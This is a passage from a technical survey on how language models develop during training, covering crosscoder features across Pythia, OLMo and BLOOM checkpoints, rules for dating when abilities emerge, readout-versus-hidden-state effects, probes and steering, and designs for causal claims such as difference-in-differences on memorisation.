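The team studied Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and a BLOOM model of about the same size. For each, it chose four checkpoints where accuracy or the hidden states changed noticeably and trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and groups of three. Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. These are some of the features from the crosscoder for its three later checkpoints:

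| The feature responds to | RelIE at 1B tokens | RelIE at 4B tokens | RelIE at 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied heavily on particular words and endings. Later it used broader grammatical categories. The important features kept changing between 4 and 286 billion tokens, although accuracy barely changed. Tigges and colleagues found a similar pattern in circuits. OLMo-1B showed the same general trend over a longer period, but seems to have kept more of its simple features, such as those responding to line breaks.

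After 6 billion tokens of training, the multilingual BLOOM model often had separate features for the same grammatical role in different languages. By 341 billion tokens, the languages shared more of their ten most important features. The increase was clearest among languages written in Latin script. Hindi and Arabic shared less, and most of Hindi's overlap with other languages came from features for punctuation and brackets.

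The crosscoders described an early Pythia checkpoint better than a late one. Replacing the model's hidden states with the crosscoders' reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 at 286 billion. An increase of 0.54 means that the model gives the correct token, on average, about 58% of the probability it gave before the replacement. The late checkpoint may therefore use important features that the crosscoders missed.

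To test RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important features for each task one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints. RelIE's average rank correlation with this comparison was 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo, against 0.787 and 0.843 for a ratio of decoder norms. RelIE should do better on this test because it estimates the effect of removing a feature. The test therefore mainly shows that this fast gradient-based estimate is accurate, not that the features are the right units of analysis.

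### How much do the results depend on the method?

A crosscoder feature's activations are shared across checkpoints, so it has one set of strongest examples and one label for the whole run. If a feature for all plural nouns narrowed to plural nouns for people, the crosscoder would have to blend the two versions or treat them as separate features. Blending them would hide the change, and separating them would make one continuous development look like one feature disappearing and another appearing. SAE-Track can show changes of meaning, but a dictionary entry may also switch to an unrelated property.

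Ge and colleagues reply that merging unrelated features would worsen the reconstruction, because the features are active on different tokens. Their crosscoders reconstructed each checkpoint about as well as autoencoders trained on that checkpoint alone, so large-scale merging of unrelated features is unlikely. This result is weaker evidence against merging close variants of a feature, which would reduce accuracy only slightly.

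**Dictionary size affects when features seem to appear.** Ge and colleagues found three features in Pythia-160M that all responded to long passages with repeated text, but each was present during a separate period of training. They then looked for features with similar directions in dictionaries of different sizes. After step 2,000, each checkpoint had almost exactly one such feature, but larger dictionaries split the training period among more features. The team found this splitting mostly in features that are active often.

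Most induction features in Pythia-6.9B appeared after step 10,000, although induction heads form near step 1,000. The late features may be refined versions of earlier ones, which could explain the gap. A single norm curve is not enough to tell, but searching earlier checkpoints for similar decoder vectors would help settle the question.

**The sparsity penalty can make old features look new.** *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model. Many features seemed to exist only in the chat model because their decoder norm was near zero in the base model. Some were present in the base model, but so weakly that the penalty removed them, as in the calculation above. In other cases, the crosscoder had represented the same information in the base model with different features.

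The team detected these cases by measuring how well a supposedly new feature could explain the base model's hidden states when given the best-fitting strength there. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch, had far fewer false differences. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports a related problem, that features found in only one model tend to respond to many unrelated things and so are hard to interpret. A feature that seems to exist at just one checkpoint deserves similar caution.

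Bayazit and colleagues used the type of penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise. Measuring causal effects doesn't fully solve the problem, because a feature whose decoder vector has shrunk to zero at a checkpoint will also have no measured effect there. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong contributions, so it distorts strong features less. But for weak contributions the penalty still rises almost in proportion to their strength, so the method may still miss a feature that is just starting to form.

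As their best control, they trained a linear probe for each feature in a small dictionary, at every checkpoint, to predict from the hidden states whether the feature was active. The probe's error and the decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.87, so a feature's activity tended to be easier to predict where its norm was high. This supports using the norm as a measure of a feature's strength. It doesn't show whether the crosscoder has divided the features correctly, because the probes' training labels came from the crosscoder's own activations.

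The choice of checkpoints limits what a crosscoder can detect. Ge and colleagues repeated the analysis with 16 checkpoints instead of 32 and found nearly the same trends, but with less precise timing. The pattern also held for two other seeds of Pythia-160M and when they trained the crosscoder on a different text collection. A GPT-2 model showed the two stages too, except that its initialisation features peaked later. They attribute the later peak to large position signals, which made the other features look weaker after scaling. They could not test OLMo or BLOOM because those models' early checkpoints are too sparse.

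A crosscoder for three checkpoints is more sensitive to which ones are chosen. It can't detect a feature that formed and disappeared between them. Bayazit and colleagues warn that their conclusions depend on the choice of checkpoints. They also compared pairs of checkpoints to check the main trend, and trained every crosscoder with three seeds.

**Labels depend on a feature's strongest examples.** A feature that responds most strongly to "students" may also respond weakly to many unrelated words, which a list of top examples would not show. Xu and colleagues labelled features by hand and note that this is subjective. Bayazit and colleagues hid the RelIE values from annotators, so they could not give late features more abstract labels just because they expected them. Some of the most important features received no label, including several specific to late checkpoints, so the shift towards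 grammatical categories describes only the features that people could interpret.

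## How is the moment of learning dated, and what distorts the date?

To say that a Pythia model learned a grammatical rule at step 1,000, a researcher has to decide what to measure, how high the measure must be and how long it must stay there. These choices can move the date by thousands of steps. Most tests of what a model has learned rely on its outputs, which can also distort the date because the matrix that produces them is still changing quickly early in training.

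### Choosing an onset rule

An onset rule consists of a measure, a threshold and usually a persistence requirement, the number of successive checkpoints at which the measure must stay above the threshold. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each and gets these scores:

| Step | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 52 | 61 | 57 | 66 | 71 | 75 |

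With a threshold of 60, the onset is step 1,000. If the score has to stay above 60 for three checkpoints in a row, the onset is step 3,000. The stricter rule reduces false alarms from lucky guesses. A model that only guesses will get 61 or more answers right about 2% of the time, so over 20 checkpoints the first rule has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm, if the guesses at different checkpoints are independent. However, the stricter rule also gives a later date to an ability that is real but unsteady.

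*Learning to Read Out*, by Matteo He and colleagues, applies a rule of this kind to word categories such as animals. The team trained a classifier to tell from a token's row in the readout whether the word belongs to a category, a task on which guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The onset is the first of three successive checkpoints with an accuracy of at least 0.55 and at least 0.05 above the value at step 0. In Pythia-160M, all 35 categories passed by step 1,000, 19 of them at step 256. One of these dates was an artefact, because variants of the same word, such as "dog" and "Dog", could be split between the training and test tokens. When the team kept variants together, that date's category did not pass at any checkpoint.

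Whatever the rule, the date is an interval between two checkpoints. In Pythia, an onset at "step 1,000" means the ability appeared between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens. Two abilities with this date could have appeared in either order, up to 488 steps apart.

### Can the choice of score create a jump?

Suppose an answer consists of five tokens, and the model gives each correct token the same probability p. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the probability of getting the whole answer right, p⁵, goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. A score that counts only fully correct answers therefore stays low for a long time and then rises sharply, even though p rises at a constant rate.

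Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025), meaning abilities that seem to appear suddenly once models are large enough. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their main evidence is that accuracy and exact-match scores jump while the loss or the probability of each token follows a smooth curve. They compared models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to successive checkpoints of one model.

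In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart on 12 tasks. On eight tasks, performance improved from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), it stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. The threshold was about the same for all three sizes. The 2.2 figure would not carry over to other models, because a loss value depends on the tokenizer and the data.

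For the exam questions, the team replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option, and the flat stretch remained. The team also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but a model can lower it without learning anything about the questions. With four options, a model that picks one at random with full confidence gets an average Brier score of 1.5. If it instead gives each option a probability of 25%, its score falls to 0.75 but its accuracy stays at 25%.

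Du and colleagues therefore show that a late onset can persist when the metric changes, but they do not show a sudden jump, because performance rose gradually after the threshold. Other evidence on suddenness is mixed. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of thousands of finished models from a public leaderboard, which found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's text, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers and scored them by the highest loss on any token of the answer, a continuous counterpart of exact match. The results for different seeds still fell into two separate groups.

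The scale used for a continuous score also affects when learning appears to begin. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.01% to 0.1% to 1%, a graph of the probability looks flat, while a graph of its logarithm rises steadily. A paper that dates an onset should show both an all-or-nothing score and a continuous one, and state which one the date comes from.

### Learning curves for single tokens

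An average over many examples can hide what happens to each of them. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed a million tokens, each in its own context, through 222 checkpoints in each of five training runs of a 124M-parameter model. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on single tokens often dropped or rose suddenly. These changes were not just noise, because a token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to 99.93% of the other curves, even though the runs had different initial weights and data orders.

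The team dated the learning of a token using its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives it. They fitted a smooth curve to the surprisal and defined the age of acquisition as the point where the curve first falls halfway from chance to its minimum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, chance is 15.6 bits. If the curve's minimum is 3.6 bits, a probability of about 8%, the token counts as acquired at 9.6 bits. The model then gives it a probability of only 0.13%, so a token can count as acquired when the model is still far from predicting it correctly.

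The halfway rule can also give a date to something the model never learned. If surprisal never falls below 15.0 bits, the halfway point is 15.3 bits, which the model may pass almost immediately. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 examples that were among the least predictable from their preceding words and also had some of the earliest ages of acquisition. In 96% of them, surprisal never improved on chance by more than 5%. Also requiring a minimum improvement would remove most of these false dates.

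Forgetting also distorts the date, because the rule uses the first crossing. Of 269 tokens that the model largely forgot at some point but predicted very well by the end, 92% had a sudden rise in surprisal from which the model later recovered.

A fall in surprisal doesn't show what the model has learned. After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. The surprisal of "the" had fallen everywhere by then, including in sentences where grammar requires it, but the models had learned only that the word is common. Token frequency alone explained 76% of the variation in age of acquisition.

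### Abrupt changes inside a smooth loss

If a model acquires a hundred skills abruptly but at different times, the average loss can still fall smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to recover such changes without deciding in advance which skills to look for. It splits the loss by example and also by the direction in which the weights move:

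change in loss on an example ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved)

If the loss on an example has a slope of −2 in some direction and the weights move 0.1 that way, that direction accounts for a change of −0.2. Another direction may contribute +0.15 in the same interval, so the example's total loss barely changes. POLCA uses the directions in which the loss curves most sharply and adds a correction for that curvature. It then groups examples whose loss changes at similar times along the same direction.

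The team tested POLCA on a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. In 247 + 185, the units add up to 12, so the model has to carry a 1 to the tens. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position but not by whether they involved a carry. Digits that involved a carry made up at most 51% of any of these groups, compared with 97% of the purest POLCA group. More than a third of the POLCA groups, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss, changed abruptly after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat.

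To date a change, the team compares two neighbouring intervals:

date = the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

If f measures improvement and takes the values 0, 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7 at regular intervals, the formula is largest at the third value, just before the steep rise. Kangaslahti and colleagues write the formula with f as the loss. When the loss falls, the formula is largest where the drop levels off, so the sign has to be reversed to find where the drop starts.

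In a 40M model trained on Wikipedia, some groups matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. But an abrupt change along one direction may not show in the model's behaviour, because other directions can cancel it. The result also depends on which directions the researcher chooses. For each direction, the team excluded the tokens whose loss rose along it, which were nearly half of the tokens in the addition task. POLCA would be hard to apply to the public suites because it used measurements every 20 steps in that task, while Pythia has checkpoints only every 1,000 steps for most of a run.

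### Did the hidden state change, or the readout?

All the output measures so far, continuous or not, pass through the readout. The readout has one row of numbers, w, for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score, or logit, is the dot product of this row with the last hidden state h. Between two checkpoints, the score can change for three reasons:

Δ(h · w) = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from the change in the hidden state, the second from the change in the readout, and the third from both changing together. The scores alone aren't enough to separate the three terms.

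Suppose a model's hidden state h has two dimensions, and the second records whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A plural subject gives h = (1, 2) and a singular one gives h = (1, −2). The model chooses between "are" and "is" by the sign of w · h, where w is the row for "are" in the unembedding matrix minus the row for "is". If w = (−1, 0) at an early checkpoint, then w · h is −1 for both subjects. The model therefore always prefers "is" and is right only for singular subjects, even though its hidden states already separate singular from plural perfectly.

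At a later checkpoint, the plural state is (1, 3) and the difference between the rows is (−1, 1). The result is now 2, and the model prefers "are". The increase of 3 breaks down as follows:

| Source of the change | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (0, 1) · (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Readout | (1, 2) · (0, 1) | 2 |
| Both together | (0, 1) · (0, 1) | 1 |

The output suggests that the model learned to recognise plurals between the two checkpoints, but it could already do so at the earlier one.

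Given "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 prefers "is", but passing the same hidden state through the readout from the end of training makes "are" the preferred word. A later switch to "are" in the model's output could therefore come from a change in the readout, the hidden state or both. The logit lens has the same ambiguity, as do some scores for attention heads, including those that Tigges and colleagues used to date name movers. The prefix-matching score for induction heads doesn't depend on the readout because it measures attention directly.

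### Probes and readout swaps

*Learning to Read Out* separates the two sources with two tests. A linear probe reads the answer from the hidden state without using any readout. A readout swap keeps the hidden state and replaces the readout with one from another checkpoint. The team tried the readouts of all the other sampled checkpoints except the last, and reported the best result. Together, the tests distinguish several situations:

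| Probe | Model's own readout | Best other readout | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than at step 0 | Chance | Chance | The model has not yet learned to encode the information in a linear form |
| High | Chance | High | The information is there, and the readout lags behind |
| High | Chance | Chance | The information is there, but in a direction that none of the readouts uses |
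| High | High | High | The model encodes the information and expresses it |

Pythia-6.9B was in the third situation at step 512. The task was to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". The probe was right 93% of the time, up from 60% at step 0, while the model's own readout scored 50% and the best other readout 49%. The model's own accuracy had risen by step 1,000 and was 100% by step 2,000. Pythia-1B had a similar gap at step 512, with the probe at 97% and the output at 50%.

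The probe's lead over the output is visible at only one checkpoint, so its true length is unknown. If the only problem had been a late readout, later readouts should have worked on the step-512 states, but they failed. The hidden states probably had to change too, so that the information lay in a direction the readout could use.

Swaps did help with ordinary next-token prediction, but mostly in languages other than English, which makes up nearly all of Pythia's training data. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1,000 readout lowered the loss of Pythia-1B's step-256 states by 1.50, but only 2.3% of the predicted tokens were English. For English, the best readout lowered the loss by just 0.05, and the step-1,000 readout raised it by 0.73. The readout's lag on English was therefore small by step 256.

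The readout from the end of training needs particular caution because it is not a neutral way to inspect early states. Applying it to Pythia-1B's step-1,000 states raised agreement accuracy from 80% to 92.5%, but first rotating it to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible lowered accuracy to 57%. The gain therefore depends on how the two readouts are oriented.

**A probe needs a baseline at step 0.** In Pythia-6.9B, before any training, a probe could already identify the recipient in sentences about giving with 92% accuracy and choose the larger of two numbers with 86%. An untrained network's activations still contain information about which tokens it received and in what order, and a probe can learn to do the task from that. High accuracy at an early checkpoint is therefore evidence of learning only if accuracy at step 0 was much lower. The probe also does not always succeed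 before the model's output does. For choosing between "himself" and "herself", the two improved together.

### When does Pythia's readout reorganise?

The team tracked the readout itself by fitting a crosscoder to its rows at 32 checkpoints. They combined six kinds of change, such as how much features grow and how far their directions rotate, into a score that is high only when several happen together. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, which is 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. Induction heads form at about the same time.

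The changes could coincide by chance, so the team randomly shifted each of the six measures in time, 200 times, and counted how often the shifted versions scored as high as the originals. The p-value was 0.005 for the 160M and 1B models, the lowest possible with 200 shifts, and 0.04 for the 6.9B. Of the 21 crosscoders the team fitted to Pythia, 20 gave the same window. The 6.9B result is less stable. When the team repeated the analysis on random samples of that model's features, only 222 of 400 samples gave that window.

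The evidence from OLMo 2 7B is weaker. The score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, which is 1% to 3% of the main training stage, but p was 0.12, so the coincidence could well be due to chance. The two windows are also far apart in tokens, at about 1 to 3 billion for Pythia and roughly 38 to 120 billion for OLMo 2 7B, so a Pythia date would be a poor guide to the OLMo window even if that window is real.

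### Changing how fast the readout learns

In Pythia, the readout and the rest of the model always develop together. To separate them, researchers trained 31M-parameter models from the same initial weights on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, changing only the readout's learning rate.

| Readout's learning rate | Median step at which readout features peak | Step of fastest change in feature strength | Final loss |
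|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of normal | 128 | 2,048 | 3.41 |
| Normal | 64 | 1,024 | 3.38 |
| Four times normal | 32 | 512 | 3.37 |

Each fourfold increase moved both dates one checkpoint earlier. The gap between probe and output closed by step 2,048 in the slowest run and by step 1,024 in the others. At step 128, the fastest run had a loss 1.20 lower than the normal run, so it gave the correct token about 3.3 times as much probability on average. This advantage had almost disappeared by the end, so comparing the runs only at step 128 would have made one recipe look far better.

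These runs are good evidence that the readout's learning rate can shift developmental dates, but they cover only one small setting. The team trained each model once and stopped before the learning rate began to fall. The readout has about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with 10% in Pythia-1B, so its effect may be smaller in larger models. The probe predicted only how common the next token would be, so the date for a grammatical rule might not move in the same way.

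The team also lists limits that apply to the whole study. The probes are linear and look only at the final hidden state, so they can miss information stored elsewhere or in a more complex form. The tasks offer two answers, and ranking the right one higher is easier than producing it. In one type of sentence, the fully trained Pythia-6.9B ranked the correct verb above the incorrect one 75% of the time, but never ranked it first among all possible predictions.

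### Readable, expressed and steerable

Xun adds another measure to the comparison: whether changing the hidden state along the probe's direction changes the answer. The study covers six Pythia models from 160M to 12B, eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000, and four families of tasks. It has three measures:

- **Internal readability** is how well a probe separates the two classes of examples. The scale is the probability that a random example from one class gets a higher score than a random example from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
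- **Behavioural readability** is the same quantity calculated from the model's output, using the score of the designated answer minus the highest score of any other token.
- **Causal efficacy** is how much the output changes when Xun adds a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction at one place in the network. Xun compares this with the effect of random vectors of the same length.

Internal readability was at least 0.99 for every model from the first checkpoint on. Behavioural readability rose much later. In the 12B model, it was 0.52 at step 1,000, 0.66 at step 16,000 and 0.91 at the end. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four others, all at steps 1,000 or 2,000, it pushed the answer the wrong way. It helped only in the 12B model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. Five effects are not many, because about two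 of the 48 combinations should meet Xun's criterion by chance alone.

Before collecting the main data, Xun fixed two hypotheses, one about whether onsets shift with model size and one about whether models progress consistently during training, along with the rules for deciding them. Both results were indeterminate. The estimated effect of size was 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.87. For training time, three models gave results in the same direction and three gave no clear result. About 35% of the individual cases moved backwards by Xun's measure of progress. Xun argues that a single onset cannot describe three abilities that develop at different speeds. That is plausible, but the planned tests neither confirmed nor refuted it.

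The gap between internal and behavioural readability fits the results on agreement, but Xun has no probe result for step 0, so some of what the probes detect may have been there before training. The data do not establish that representations become readable before they become causal. Steering did not work reliably even in the finished models, so there is no later date at which it started working.

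**Does the steering result reflect the model or a weak intervention?** Xun deliberately chose the weakest form of steering to test the common assumption that a direction that is good for reading is also good for writing. The effect stayed flat at all the strengths tested, which is evidence against the strength simply being set too low. But the standard edit never changed the answer score by more than 0.016, enough to change the odds between two tokens by 1.6%. In the 6.9B and 12B models, random vectors typically changed the score by more, about 0.03, so at those sizes the experiment could hardly have detected effects as small as the ones it measured.

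The study also lacks a positive control, an intervention at the same place that is known to change the answer. If replacing the whole hidden state there had changed the answer, the problem would lie in the probe's direction, and otherwise in the choice of place.

*Learning to Read Out* suggests that the choice of direction may explain Xun's result. The team picked the eight directions that contributed most to the agreement answer and removed them from Pythia-1B's hidden states at step 1,000. Accuracy fell from 78% to 50%, although the removal took away at most 1% of the states' length. Hidden states at that checkpoint therefore contained directions that the model's answers depended on. The comparison is only suggestive, because the task and the place in the network differ from Xun's, and the team removed information rather than adding it. Xun's result is best read as a warning that a probe's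 direction may be a poor one for steering. It doesn't show that the models left the information unused.

### What should a dating claim report?

Any date should be reported with its threshold and persistence rule, and with the two checkpoints between which the change happened, in steps and tokens. Studies of behaviour should report both accuracy and a continuous score, ideally with curves for individual examples. Dates in the first few percent of training also need a probe with its step-0 baseline and a set of readout swaps on the same examples. These checks matter less later on, because each hidden state then works best with the readout of its own or a neighbouring checkpoint. A claim that the model uses the information requires an intervention with a positive control.

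For simple agreement in Pythia-6.9B, a full report would include the finding that a probe could identify the subject's number with 93% accuracy by step 512, up from 60% before training. The model's own preference for the right verb emerged between steps 512 and 1,000 (1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens), and none of the other readouts tested revealed it earlier.

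## When does a checkpoint study show cause and not only sequence?

Checkpoints show what changed during a training run and in what order. To show that one change caused another, researchers need to compare cases that differ in the suspected cause and in as little else as possible. The table starts with observation and moves towards experiments in which researchers decide what differs. Combining checkpoints comes last because researchers use it for a different purpose, to find out which part of a process had developed by a given step.

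| Design | What researchers compare | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | The timing of two changes | That the changes may be related |
| Known data order | Text from different points in training | Whether position matters, if chance decided the order |
| Trained and untrained text | Both kinds of text at the same checkpoints | What training on the text did |
| Suppression | Runs in which a structure can or cannot form | Whether an ability depends on the structure forming |
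| Forked run | Continuations from one checkpoint | What one change does from that point on |
| Retraining on altered data | Complete runs | What the altered text contributes to the finished model |
| Combining checkpoints | Checkpoints in different roles | Which part of a process was still missing |

### Two changes at the same time

Between steps 500 and 2,000 of a Pythia run, induction heads form, feature directions change, the readout reorganises and accuracy on subject-verb agreement rises. The learning-rate warmup ends at step 1,430 and could set the timing of all these changes without any of them causing another. Repeating the run with new seeds would not rule this out, because the warmup would end at the same step every time. Changing the length of the warmup is a better test. When researchers halved the warmup in a small model, the timing of readout features barely changed.

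Even if two behaviours emerge in the same order in every training run, the first may not cause the second. Suppose a model needs 1 billion tokens to learn that "an" comes before vowels and 4 billion to learn the capitals of Europe. It will learn the grammar rule first in every run, although neither depends on the other.

A study of human reading shows how far timing can take an argument. People spend longer on words that a language model finds surprising. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, measured how much a model's surprisal improves a statistical prediction of reading times:

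ΔLL = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without surprisal

In Pythia, this measure peaks at about 2 billion tokens and then declines, although the model keeps getting better at predicting text. Earlier researchers had treated the token count itself as what mattered. Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that the cause was the specialised attention heads that form at about the same time, including induction heads and heads that follow grammatical relations.

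To separate the two explanations, they trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, which changes when the heads form. In some, the heads appeared after only about 64 million tokens. The peak in ΔLL moved with the heads in three of the four sets of reading data, so it is not tied to 2 billion tokens. But changing the batch size probably also shifts the timing of many other developments, and one of those could be causing the peak instead.

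A model without attention layers showed no decline at the point where models with one and two attention layers began to decline, which suggests that attention is involved. Induction heads alone cannot explain the decline, because the one-layer model also declined and cannot form them. Aoyama and Wilcox ablated heads one at a time. In Pythia-70M at 2 billion tokens, removing strong induction heads tended to improve the fit to one set of reading times, but in the small GPT-2 models it often made the fit worse. The timing evidence therefore does not show which aspect of attention is responsible.

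### Using the order of the training data

EleutherAI shuffled the sequences before training Pythia, so whether a passage appeared early or late in training was random. This creates a natural experiment on the effect of position. If models memorise late passages more often than early ones, differences in their content are unlikely to be the reason.

Biderman and colleagues expected later text to be memorised more, because the model would have had less time to absorb it into its general knowledge. For each sequence in the corpus, they gave the 12B model the first 32 tokens and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then counted the memorised sequences in each batch of 512. If every sequence has the same small chance of being memorised, wherever it comes in training, these counts should follow a Poisson distribution:

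P(k memorised sequences in a batch) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

Under a Poisson distribution with an average of 4 memorised sequences per batch, about 1.8% of batches would contain none and about 2.1% would contain nine or more. The real counts fitted a Poisson distribution very well on both versions of the Pile, and the team concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation.

The fit rules out a large effect but is a weak test for a gradual one. If the average fell steadily from 4.4 per batch at the start of training to 3.6 at the end, a drop of 18%, the variance of the counts would rise only from 4 to about 4.05. Plotting the share of memorised sequences against their position would reveal such a trend more easily.

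Knowing the order of the training data also lets researchers count how often something had appeared in it by a given checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues did this for numbers in arithmetic questions such as "What is 24 times 7?" and for the people and things named in trivia questions. For arithmetic, they compared accuracy for each first number (0 to 99) with how often that number had appeared so far. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to correlate with frequency after step 65,000, or 45% of the way through training. This correlation was largely absent in smaller models. For multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most frequent and least frequent tenth of numbers widened as training went on.

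This result is weaker evidence of cause than the one on position, because these frequencies were not assigned at random. Common numbers such as 10 and 20 are also easy to multiply, so their frequency may not be why models do better on them. Step 65,000 may also be when the larger models became good enough for an existing effect of frequency to show, rather than when the effect began. A model that gets almost every question wrong cannot do better on common numbers than on rare ones, and models below 1 billion parameters hardly ever answered correctly.

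### Comparing trained and untrained text

A model gets better at predicting a passage partly because it trained on that passage and partly because it is improving at text in general. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, separated the two with a method from economics called difference-in-differences. It compares passages that the model has just trained on with validation passages that it never sees:

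effect = [Y꜀(g) − Y₍g−1₎(g)] − [Y꜀(∞) − Y₍g−1₎(∞)]

Y is the average log-probability that the model assigns to a group of passages. The subscript is the checkpoint, and the brackets show the group, which is g for passages used at step g and ∞ for the validation passages. Suppose the average rises from −5,200 to −5,150 for the trained passages and from −5,210 to −5,180 for the validation passages. Training on the first group therefore raised its average by 50 − 30 = 20.

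The estimate rests on two assumptions. The first (parallel trends) is that, if the model had not trained on the passages, its scores on them would have improved as much as its scores on the validation passages. Shuffling makes this plausible. The two groups need not be equally difficult, since each is compared only with its own earlier score. The second (no anticipation) is that training on a passage has no effect before it happens. Near-copies earlier in the corpus would violate this assumption, because the model would already have partly learned the passage, so the team used the deduplicated Pythia models to reduce this risk.

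Lesci and colleagues sampled 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 validation sequences, and evaluated them at 96 checkpoints from step 0 to step 95,000. The immediate effect of training on a sequence shrank over the run, roughly in line with the learning rate. The effect was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and the 70M model showed no lasting effect. Where the effect lasted, it levelled off after about 25,000 further steps. By step 95,000, it was no longer detectable for many groups of sequences, and it was strongest for the groups seen most recently.

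The team notes that this seems to contradict the Poisson result, and attributes the difference to the measures and statistical methods. Both results could well be true. A small rise in the average log-probability of recent text would leave the number of exactly reproduced passages almost unchanged, especially if most of those passages are predictable or repeated many times. Biderman and colleagues' test also doesn't correct for text that the model could have produced without training on it.

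The disagreement matters to a developer who wants to train on sensitive text without the model memorising it. Lesci and colleagues recommend putting it early in training so that the model has time to forget it. Biderman and colleagues also suggest putting it early, but only so that the developer can notice a problem before training ends.

If its two assumptions hold, the method measures the effect of training on the text for groups of passages, but not for individual passages. The "immediate" effect is also approximate, because Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and the team had to treat all sequences within an interval as if the model had seen them at once.

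The role of the learning rate is less certain than the effect itself. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high rate makes each passage leave a stronger trace but also overwrites earlier traces faster. In Pythia, late passages always come with a low learning rate, so the data cannot separate the effect of a passage's position from that of the learning rate. The next-token models in the SwaFlow suite could separate them, because their learning rate stays constant after the warmup. If recent text is still remembered best in those models, a falling learning rate cannot be the whole explanation.

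### Why ablating the finished model is not enough

Barez and colleagues point out that ablating a component shows whether the model needs it at that checkpoint, but not whether the ability arose because the component formed.

A component in the final checkpoint may have taken over a job that another part of the model did first, as the later successor head did in Pythia-160M. Ablating it would reduce performance, even though the model had the ability long before the component took on that role. A component that was essential for learning may also no longer be used by the end of training, so removing it has no effect.

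Removing a part that does nothing useful can also damage a model, as Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues explain in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). Suppose a head adds 3 to a word's score and a later layer has learned to subtract 3. The two cancel out, but removing the head leaves the score 3 too low.

A component's effect can reverse during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports that, for a period early in training, Pythia models given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" score the repeated name, John, higher than the correct one, Mary. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M scored the correct name higher in only 32% of prompts. Dahiya and Blondin then replaced the hidden states at the second "John" with those from a prompt that had a different name there. This raised the average score of the correct name minus that of the repeated name from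 −0.75 to +0.20 at step 2,000, but lowered it from +3.79 to −0.33 in the finished model. A researcher who tested only the finished model would conclude that the information in those hidden states helps the model choose the correct name, and would miss that it had the opposite effect at step 2,000.

### Suppressing a structure while it forms

To find out whether an ability depends on a structure forming, researchers have to interfere with its formation. Anthropic did this by changing the attention keys so that induction heads could form more easily. Chen and colleagues instead made a structure harder to form.

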